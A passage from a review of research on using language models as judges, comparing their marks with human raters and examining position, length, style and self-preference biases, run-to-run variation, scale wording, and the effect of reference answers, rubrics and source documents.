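|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries, Java | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Content of summaries, Python | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
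| Readability of code | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

In the usual comparison, GPT-4 beats people at judging how well a commit message explains the reason for a change, and Mistral Large beats them at judging readability. Both fall behind when compared with a held-out person instead. But Mistral Large's gap on readability isn't statistically significant, and GPT-4 trails by only 0.03, so GPT-4 came close to matching a person at judging how well a message explains the reason for a change.

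### Do judges do better on disputed items?

An overall figure for a judge combines items that everyone agrees on with items that divide people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, in *Beyond Correlation* (2025), grouped items by how much the human raters agreed and measured the judge separately in each group. They found that on disputed items a judge can agree with the majority label more closely than people agree with one another. Using this grouping, He and colleagues ask whether judges really are better than people on those items.

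An item counts as disputed because these particular raters disagreed about it, sometimes by chance. Measuring the same raters on the same items is therefore bound to make them look unreliable. The judge doesn't have this disadvantage, because its ratings played no part in choosing the items.

He and colleagues use two controls for this selection effect. In the first, on the commit messages, they split the six raters into two groups of three. They use the first group's ratings to decide which messages count as disputed, and the second group's ratings for the pooled label and the human baseline. They repeat this for all 20 possible choices of the first group. In the second control, they treat one rater's marks as if they came from a judge and use the remaining raters to decide which items are disputed. If that rater also appears to beat the others, the selection alone can produce the advantage.

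On the 200 commit messages whose reasons people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. A held-out person's agreement with the pooled label was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead of 0.06 over that person was not statistically significant. With separate groups for sorting and scoring, the lead shrank to 0.03. When the team compared GPT-4 with individual raters without using a pooled label, it had a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07.

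On the disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo led the held-out person by 0.43 in both Java and Python when judging content. When a person took the judge's place, that person led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same test. A lead of this size therefore isn't evidence that a judge is better than people at hard cases.

Selecting items where everyone agreed has the opposite effect, because human agreement on them is perfect by definition. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement on the content of those summaries was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python, which makes it look worse than it is. For the commit messages, He and colleagues ran a fairer check by sorting items without the held-out person's ratings. Human agreement fell from 1 to 0.93 on what changed and 0.76 on why, but GPT-4 was still significantly behind, so it does miss some ratings that people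 readily agree on.

Newer models were not consistently better. Using the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on the reasons for commits, below GPT-4's 0.75. This comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original studies chose them, and GPT-4's prompt, for agreeing best with these same human ratings. Even so, the result resembles the one on MT-Bench, where two years of progress in models hardly raised agreement with people.

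### One exam answer, three marks

Akarajaradwong and colleagues show what can cause a low alpha. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked 15 essay answers from a mock bar exam, and 26 models marked the same answers. All of them used the question, the official marking regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

One candidate reached the right conclusions on both parts of a company-law question. The answer discussed good faith but never cited Section 1023/1, the decisive provision in the reference answer. The examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0–1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7–8 if it is good, but no rule covers a missing citation. The examiner who gave it 1 thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while the other two thought the candidate had made the point without naming the section.

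Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scored the same answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Those scores fall in a middle level for "acceptable" reasoning, which no examiner chose. All three models identified the missing section, so they differed from the examiners only in how much weight they gave it.

If the researcher pools the examiners' marks, the median gives a label of 7 and the mean gives 5.3. The models look almost perfect when compared with the mean, although none of them agrees with any examiner.

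Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for these three models. Nearly all of the difference comes from this one question:

| Answers | Examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| The company-law question (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| The other two questions (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Fifteen answers are too few for precise figures (the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' overall alpha is −0.09 to 0.71), but the disagreement follows a clear pattern. The strict examiner gave low marks to all three answers that omitted the citation. On the remaining 12, that examiner's average mark was only slightly lower than the others'.

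Most of the 26 models marked closer to the lenient examiners. On the three disputed answers, 22 models averaged at least 5, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano was near the strict examiner, with marks of 1, 0.5 and 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models converge on the majority reading and that none reproduces the minority one. The second conclusion is better supported, because the lenient examiners' marks ranged from 6 to 8, and a model that averaged 5.2 is counted as agreeing with them when its marks may reflect a middle position.

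Consistency between the models is valuable to candidates. The pass mark for all three questions is 15 out of 30, so a difference of six or seven marks on one question could decide the result, and nobody should fail because of which examiner marked the paper. A judge that applies the same reading every time at least treats candidates alike.

But agreement among models is weak evidence that their reading is right. Models are trained on overlapping text in similar ways, so 26 models don't give 26 independent opinions. If models had done all the marking, their agreement would also have hidden the gap in the regulation that the examiners' dispute exposed. The Bar Council could close that gap by deciding how many marks to deduct for a missing citation. Agreement would then show that the markers were following a rule, and a judge that gave 5.5 when the rule required 1 would be wrong.

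Choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners' average doesn't solve this problem. It tends to reject any judge that takes the strict reading, because two of the three examiners took the other one. With only three examiners, nobody can tell whether the strict reading is rare among Thai examiners or whether a different three would mostly have chosen it.

### Pooling ratings or keeping them all

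The case for pooling ratings is strongest when disagreement comes mainly from mistakes. If raters' errors are independent, the average of four ratings has half the typical error of a single rating. Many uses also require a single answer. An exam candidate passes or fails, and a model in training receives one reward for each response. Exam boards often raise agreement by training their markers and settling disputes.

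The case against pooling ratings into a majority label is that a unanimous vote and a 60–40 split produce the same label. A judge that sides with the 40% is marked wrong, and the label may depend on who happened to be on the panel. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a randomly chosen panel of three will favor answer B about 35% of the time. Keeping the whole distribution of ratings lets researchers test whether the judge can predict disagreement.

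Estimating the distribution of ratings takes many more raters. Even with 25 per item, as in *Artificial Hivemind*, an estimated 60% share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The distribution also includes careless ratings as well as considered ones. It can't recover information that forced choices leave out, so the flexible and divided groups would still both show a 70–30 split.

A judge's verdicts have a distribution too. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean of this distribution works better than the most likely verdict, as Girrbach and colleagues also found. That is a good reason to keep the judge's uncertainty, but it doesn't settle how to handle disagreement between people.

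He and colleagues propose a compromise called Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. It compares the judge with each person's rating instead of a pooled label, and gives more weight to items on which people agree:

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ), where wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

For item i, Hᵢ is the average distance between two people's marks, Jᵢ is the average distance between the judge's mark and a person's, and Rᵢ is the average distance between a random mark and a person's. A score of 0 means the judge's marks are no closer to people's marks than random marks are, and 1 means they are as close as people's marks are to one another.

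Suppose three people rate three items on a scale from 1 to 5, and a random mark is equally likely to be any of the five.

| People's marks | Distance between people (H) | Distance for a random mark (R) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 |

A judge that gives 4 to each of the first two items scores 0.60, whatever it gives the third. This avoids penalizing the judge on an item with no agreed answer, but HCA therefore can't measure how well a judge handles real controversy. On the reasons for commits, the most disputed messages make up half of the set but carry only 17% of the weight.

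A judge can score above 1 without being better than people, because siding with the majority raises HCA, as it raised GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench. On the item marked 4, 4 and 3, two people differ by 0.67 on average, while a judge that gives 4 differs from a person by 0.33 on average. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for disputed items separately and keeping people to review those items.

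## What besides quality changes the mark a response gets?

Besides quality, a judge's mark can depend on where the response appears in the prompt, how long it is, who wrote it, which model is judging and what else the judge can see. To measure one of these influences, researchers vary it and keep the others fixed. The order of two answers hardly affects the best recent judges when one answer is clearly better. The influences matter more when two answers are close in quality, as good explanations and chat replies often are.

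### Order of presentation

A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges for this by showing them the MT-Bench pairs in both orders. They measured the bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first answer, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. For most of the judges, they also report a flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the verdict. They measured test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs of the same prompts.

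| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

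The last two judges have the largest position biases in the study, and they almost always give the same verdict when a prompt is repeated. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox", but a judge that always chose the first answer would also give the same verdicts on every run. Repeating a prompt reveals random variation but not a bias that is the same each time.

A small average position bias can also be misleading, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini's bias was only 0.013, but swapping the order of the answers changed 13.7% of its verdicts, and these changes favoured the first position about as often as the second. Some were probably random, since this judge was also one of the least repeatable.

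The largest position biases don't quite fit the study's own definition. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, the first position wins once and loses once, so only pairs with changed verdicts can move its share of wins away from 50%. If the judge always names a winner, the bias can therefore be at most half the flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B that limit is about 0.095, half the reported figure. Ties could explain some of the excess. The numbers would also fit if the study had reported the gap between the two positions' shares, which is twice as large. In that case, nearly all of Qwen's changed verdicts favoured the same position. The flip rate is easier to interpret because it directly measures how often the verdict depended on the order.

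The order of the answers matters much more when they are alike. To test judges' consistency in SAGE, Feng and colleagues gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each and showed them every pair of answers in both orders. As in their test of graduate students, the answers came from six very different models in the easy version and from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the hard version. The table shows how often four of the judges gave inconsistent verdicts.

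| Judge | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias in the MT-Bench audit, but its verdict still changed on a quarter of the close pairs when the answers were swapped. These figures include random variation, because the judges ran at their default settings, and they count a change from a win to a tie as a changed verdict. If two answers are equally good, a changed verdict does little harm as long as the researcher uses both orders. Such changes matter more in training, where a model often learns from comparisons between its own similar answers and an arbitrary verdict determines the reward.

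Feng and colleagues think judges are inconsistent because they change their criteria from one pair of responses to the next, a behavior the researchers call "situational preference". When they had a judge write one set of criteria per question and reuse it for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. This supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the effect of order from random variation. They send each original prompt twice and the altered prompt once, then calculate

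excess = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by repetition

If swapping two answers changes 18% of verdicts and repeating the same prompt changes 6%, swapping adds 12 percentage points. In one reported test, LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. However, each pair came from training data and had a preferred and a rejected answer, so the answers were probably easier to tell apart than six answers from one model.

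### Length and style

Norman and colleagues also correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with studies from 2023 in which length and style accounted for 20–40% of the variance in verdicts, which would correspond to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63. They conclude that length has become much less of a problem over the past two generations of models.

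The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B, all released in 2024, and their correlations were also close to zero. Yet Lukassen and colleagues note that Saito and colleagues (2023) found that judges favoured longer answers more than people did, and that Dubois and colleagues (2024) also found a clear preference for length. Norman and colleagues tested no judge from 2023, so the difference in findings may come from the method as much as from the models.

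The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction, but 17 of the 21 judges had correlations below 0.005. One possible cause is that the judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. If the calculation swapped the answers without reversing the sign of the length difference, the two orders would cancel out and hide any preference for length. Recalculating the correlation separately for each order would show whether this happened.

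Even a correctly calculated correlation of zero between verdicts and length would not rule out length bias, because it takes no account of quality. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60% of pairs, and a judge picks the longer one half the time. Its verdicts have no overall relationship with length, but it chooses longer answers more often than it should. Conversely, if longer answers are usually better, a perfect judge's verdicts will correlate positively with length. The correlation can only show whether verdicts on this set, with this prompt, tended to follow length overall.

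A controlled test changes the length of an answer without improving it. CALM, a collection of bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues adapted for their study, uses GPT-4 Turbo to pad the worse of two answers to each of 500 questions. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer, because a judge that penalizes padding would otherwise pass the test easily. Such tests isolate padding well, but padding is harder to identify in real explanations. Answer B about the blue sky is longer than Answer A partly because it includes an experiment and a point about violet light. Whether those additions are padding or substance depends on what the ten-year-old wants to know.

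Style can also affect the mark. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI judges and people. Lukassen and colleagues found the largest style effect in typed decision models, which are judges such as JEV that return probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models were more biased overall than the LLM judges of 2026, so the figure doesn't apply to judges that write out their reasoning.

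### Preference for a model's own writing

Feedback on students' work is a useful case because it is a kind of explanation that both people and models can write. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) took 90 answers from an introductory programming course, each describing a piece of code in plain English. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 feedback messages and OpenAI's o1 wrote 90, all meant to help the student improve the answer without giving away the solution.

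Three researchers scored each message from 0 to 2 on five criteria, without knowing who had written it. The criteria were whether the message acknowledged what the student had got right, identified a flaw, gave useful guidance, avoided revealing the answer and sounded conversational. The human score for each criterion was the median of the three researchers' scores. o1 then scored all 360 messages with the same rubric.

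People gave o1's feedback an average of 8.50 out of 10, somewhat higher than the teaching assistants' overall average of about 7.9. The assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. As a judge, o1 widened the gap by scoring its own feedback higher than people did and the assistants' feedback lower, and both differences were statistically significant. Its scores were higher for itself on acknowledging, identifying and concealing, and lower for the assistants on acknowledging and guidance.

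Leniency alone can't explain this pattern, because it would have raised everyone's scores. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the pattern to self-preference, but the study had only one judge and no feedback from other models, so o1 may instead have favoured any feedback with features common in model-written text. o1 also misjudged the human feedback in ways unrelated to self-preference. People scored one assistant's feedback at 9.63 and another's at 7.03, while o1 rated the two about equally.

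Length doesn't explain the result well. o1's messages averaged 61 words, and the assistants' averages ranged from 18 to 83. The human raters gave the assistant who wrote the longest feedback a 7.80, partly because that assistant gave away too much of the answer.

Judges may also prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues cite research by Wataoka and colleagues that supports this idea. If it is right, using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias, since models trained on similar data find one another's writing predictable. A fuller test would have both people and several models write and judge responses, to separate a preference for one's own text from a preference for model-written text in general.

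The practical risk is clearest when researchers compare AI tutors with human ones. Here people and the judge agreed that the model did better on average, but the judge exaggerated the difference. If the model and the human tutors had been equally good, the same bias could have led the judge to rate the model higher.

### Repeated runs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each model compared each pair 50 times and gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10, also 50 times. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one.

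On average, 13.6% of runs differed, but the variation was concentrated in some tasks. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but both judges exceeded 20% on eight tasks. The highest rate was 56%, which can exceed 50% because the judge could also choose a tie. Flip rates were below 5% for general knowledge and roleplay and higher for coding, writing and reasoning, although each category had only a few tasks.

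Yagubyan describes these as identical evaluations, but the order of the answers was random in each run, so some of the changed verdicts may reflect position bias. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it to zero cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that much of the variation came from this randomness. Even at zero, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one task.

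The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer, because answer A won on 21 of 29 tasks. But GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A, and the stronger GPT-4o wrote every answer B. With the order randomised, GPT-4o-mini could have produced the same result by preferring its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

Repeated marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average difference between two competing answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single mark of 8 for one answer and 9 for another is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

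Taking the most common verdict from several runs reduces this variation. A single run matched the 50-run verdict 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and eleven runs 95%. The less stable tasks needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may still be wrong. If the judge favours long answers or its own writing, more runs will make its verdicts more stable without removing the bias.

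### Choice of judge

Changing the judge can affect the verdict more than rerunning the same judge. Yagubyan ran two judges 50 times each on 29 tasks, and their most common verdicts matched on 22 (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. With that many runs, random variation explains little of the disagreement. In three of the seven mismatches, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, which suggests that they had different thresholds for calling one answer better. Both models come from the same company, and judges from different companies may differ more.

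Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, found even weaker agreement on marks. Four small open-weight judges rated the truthfulness of the same short answers from 1 to 5, and their alpha was only 0.235. The questions had known correct answers, which the judges couldn't see.

Some of this disagreement is only a difference in severity, like the gap between Sunkavalli's essay judges. Such a gap changes pass rates and means that marks from two studies with different judges can't be compared directly.

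### Wording of the scale and the instructions

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed how they presented a five-level scale without changing what the levels meant. They listed the levels from best to worst or in random order, and replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows the rank correlation between each of two judges' marks and human marks on FLASK, a set of about 2,000 responses.

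| Presentation of the scale | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, from 1 up to 5 | 0.553 | 0.504 |
| Numbers, from 5 down to 1 | 0.575 | 0.489 |
| Numbers, in random order | 0.559 | 0.478 |
| Letters | 0.556 | 0.487 |
| Roman numerals | 0.554 | 0.461 |

For GPT-4o the changes are small, and the usual layout is slightly worse than the alternatives. The small Qwen model loses more. No layout was best for every judge, so an evaluator can't assume that a layout that helps GPT-4o will help another model.

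Li and colleagues also looked at how often judges used each mark, which a correlation doesn't show. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5, whereas Mistral Small favoured 4. Changing the order or labels of the levels had little effect on these patterns. Including an example answer with a mark attached had a stronger effect. When that mark was from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the new response a similar mark.

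The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the comparison instructions without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and task. Each verdict came from 20 runs, so a few of the changes may have happened by chance on tasks that were nearly tied.

Asking for marks instead of a comparison can also change the outcome. Feng and colleagues checked whether the answer with the higher mark also won when the judge compared the two directly. For GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent judge, the two methods agreed on 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones. Many of the mismatches could be pairs whose answers got equal marks. Yagubyan argues that comparisons exaggerate small differences, but a comparison may also detect a real difference that is too small to change a mark. Only human preferences could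 show which is happening.

### Seeing other people's answers

A judge that marks a reply in a group conversation may also see what everyone else said. Guerra and colleagues tested how this affects the mark. A model answered a factual question, saw statements from six named people, and then answered again. The statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed. Judges marked the second answer twice, once without the statements and once with them.

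The judge Mistral 7B gave higher marks when the six people were right and lower marks when they were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Qwen2.5 7B's marks hardly changed on that set, but they followed the same pattern as Mistral's on the other two sets.

The reverse pattern might be a contrast effect, in which an incomplete answer looks worse beside six correct ones and better beside six wrong ones. The study can't confirm this because its measure doesn't account for whether the answer being marked agreed with the six people's answers. It also doesn't show how much a judge rewards such agreement. A judge that does would give a wrong answer a higher mark when all six people make the same mistake, but would give a right answer a lower one.

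The statements also changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, the estimated support for a particular wrong answer rose from 14.2% with no statements to 32.6% when all six people endorsed it. If the judge also sees the conversation, a change in the average mark combines the effect on the answer with the effect on the judge. Marking each answer both with and without the conversation separates these effects.

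### Long answers and conversations

Most validation sets contain short responses. Responses in MT-Bench, for example, average 194 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, whose responses average about 9,250 tokens. It includes research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing, with judgments from experts.

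Without a rubric or reference answer, the judges chose the preferred piece of creative writing between 51% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The order of the two pieces had a large effect on some judges. GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of these pairs, and Kimi K2.6 did so on 10.6%. In the MT-Bench audit, GPT-4o-mini had changed only 12.7% of its verdicts when the order was swapped.

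Yet Kimi's accuracy was only 55.9%, compared with 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini. A judge that picks the same position in both orders is right once, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. If ties and failed responses were rare, Kimi must have been right on only about 57% of the pairs where it was consistent. Removing its remaining position bias would therefore help little, because its stable preferences often differ from the experts'.

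Judges' accuracy generally fell as responses got longer on the scientific surveys, the long chains of reasoning and one set of research reports, but not on creative writing. Two examples suggest how a long explanation can mislead a judge. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 and people gave it 5.87. In the other, a response of about 14,000 tokens explained a different streaming technology from the one the user had asked about. The judge gave it 8.85 and people gave it 5.37. The team chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such large errors occur.

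There is less evidence on conversations. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people equally often on the first and second turns, but the conversations were only two turns long. Chen, Haldar and colleagues describe a study by Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) in which two people and GPT-4o scored the teaching quality of 50 tutor replies from tutoring dialogues. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the two people's at 0.27 on average, but the people's scores correlated with each other at only 0.15, which is too low for a useful test of the judge.

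The judge that Gupta and colleagues validated for *Bloom* did much better on whole conversations, but it was checking for specific behaviours, such as sabotage or flattery, which are easier to define than good teaching. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would rate the quality of a long conversation.

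## Do reference answers, rubrics and source documents make scoring more reliable?

All three can help, but on different tasks. A correct reference answer helps most when a question has one right answer. A source document helps when a response has to be faithful to it, as a summary does. A rubric helps on the points its author thought to include.

| Aid | One right answer, many wordings | Several defensible answers | Only quality to judge |
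|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Large gain if the reference is right | Can make the judge fail good responses | Little to compare |
| Source document | Helps when the answer depends on the source | Large gain in checking claims against the source | Rarely applies |
| Rubric | Adds little to a reference answer | Helps on the points it names | Sets a standard, but people still apply it differently |

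### References for questions with one right answer

*No Free Labels* tests reference answers on questions that experts designed to have clear answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. The team then dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

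Five of the models also acted as judges. They graded the responses without a reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with the expert's answer as the reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa between two of the judges and the experts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Reference | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
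| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | Expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Its own answer | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Expert's answer | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Without an expert's answer, both judges were close to chance on questions they couldn't answer correctly. Having them write their own reference answers didn't solve this, because a judge that gets a question wrong then compares every response with a wrong answer. The small Qwen model did better with the expert's answer than GPT-4o did with its own. The difference was negligible on questions the judges got right (0.54 against 0.52) but large on those they got wrong (0.56 against 0.13). The two judges got different questions wrong, so the comparison isn't exact, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

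The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 when the reference was the expert's answer and 0.61 when it was GPT-4o's answer, which experts had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that someone had edited to contain a mistake. Unedited references can contain mistakes too. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references that come with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of them had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

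These results are consistent with Chandak and colleagues' findings on answer matching. They also have the same limits, because each question had one right answer and the human markers could see the reference answer.

### When the judge believes something else

A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct references in four sets of short factual questions with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with another name. Each judge marked two answers, one that matched the reference and one that didn't. A judge that follows its instructions passes the matching answer and fails the other, even when the reference is wrong. A judge that guesses or fails every answer scores 50%.

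The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' errors were mostly marking answers wrong when they matched the replaced reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could do the comparison but rejected matching answers that contradicted their own. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

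In Lee and colleagues' own results, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets, which casts doubt on their claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of AI judges. The random replacements are also stranger than anything an evaluator is likely to meet. The drops were smaller in a more realistic case, where a fact had changed since the judge's training, perhaps because models are less confident about facts that change quickly.

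A judge is sometimes right to overrule the reference. *No Free Labels* describes a judge that detected a mistake in a reference and correctly passed a response that contradicted it. An evaluator who has checked the references wants a judge that follows them, but if they are unchecked, like MT-Bench's, that judge will give a wrong mark wherever the reference is mistaken. A useful compromise would be for the judge to apply the reference and report any disagreement separately, so that a person can review the disputed items.

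### References when many answers are good

A reference can harm scoring when it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tests this on 310 news summaries in which people had labelled each sentence as correct or erroneous. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors using four different sets of material. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

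| Material beside the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| A reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The news article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Both | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference summary lowered it by 0.160, which is 82% of the gain. The reference was a good summary of the same article, written by a person, but two good summaries select different facts. A true sentence may therefore have no match in the reference, and the judge then reports it as unsupported. The paper suggests that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but does not test this explanation.

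The same thing could happen with the sky request. If the science teacher's reference doesn't mention violet light, a judge might mark down Answer B for a point that is true.

The finding comes from one set of summaries and one judge, although two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. The authors, who work for a company called Hosho, recorded their predictions before running the experiments, but outsiders can't check the timing because the predictions were kept in a private repository. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set, and most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. Their prediction that a reference would undo much of the article's benefit held.

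The same study found that a reference answer helped on questions with one correct answer, even when the judge also had the source document. Evaluators should show the judge a reference when it gives the one correct answer. When it is only an example of a good response, they should first test whether the judge does better without it.

### Source documents

Some errors can be detected only by comparing a response with its source documents. In one case from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

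A better judge could not have solved this from the answer alone. The assistant's answer would be wrong if the passages gave a price and right if they didn't, but a judge given only the answer receives the same text in both cases. It has no basis for giving different verdicts, so it must be wrong in one case. General knowledge helps only when it matches the source, and it can't show what a particular document left out.

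The study tested three judges with and without the source document on 1,100 claims from 11 datasets, where people had labelled whether the document supported each claim. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the document, which is little better than guessing, and 0.775–0.795 with it. The cheapest judge with the document did far better than the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, without it, although Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much.

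In the news-summary test, judges without the source article were too strict. Gemini flagged 80% of the correct sentences, and providing the article helped mainly by preventing such false alarms. The set-up encouraged them, because the prompt asked for errors and the team counted any error reported in at least one of three runs. Judges asked whether a response is acceptable, as in the studies of leniency, may be too lenient instead.

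The judge needs the right source, but not all of it. Giving it the correct source lowered false alarms from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer, while giving it a document that belonged to another question raised them to 20.9. On a smaller set of answers, the judge found nearly as many errors with only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, as with the full source (90.8% against 92.7%), but it raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

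Source documents don't always help. Adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and on translations out of English the judge found fewer errors with the source than without it. A source can also show that a summary is unfaithful, but not which of two faithful summaries is better. Similarly, a physics textbook would help a judge reject the claim that the sky reflects the sea, but not decide whether a ten-year-old would prefer Answer A or Answer B.

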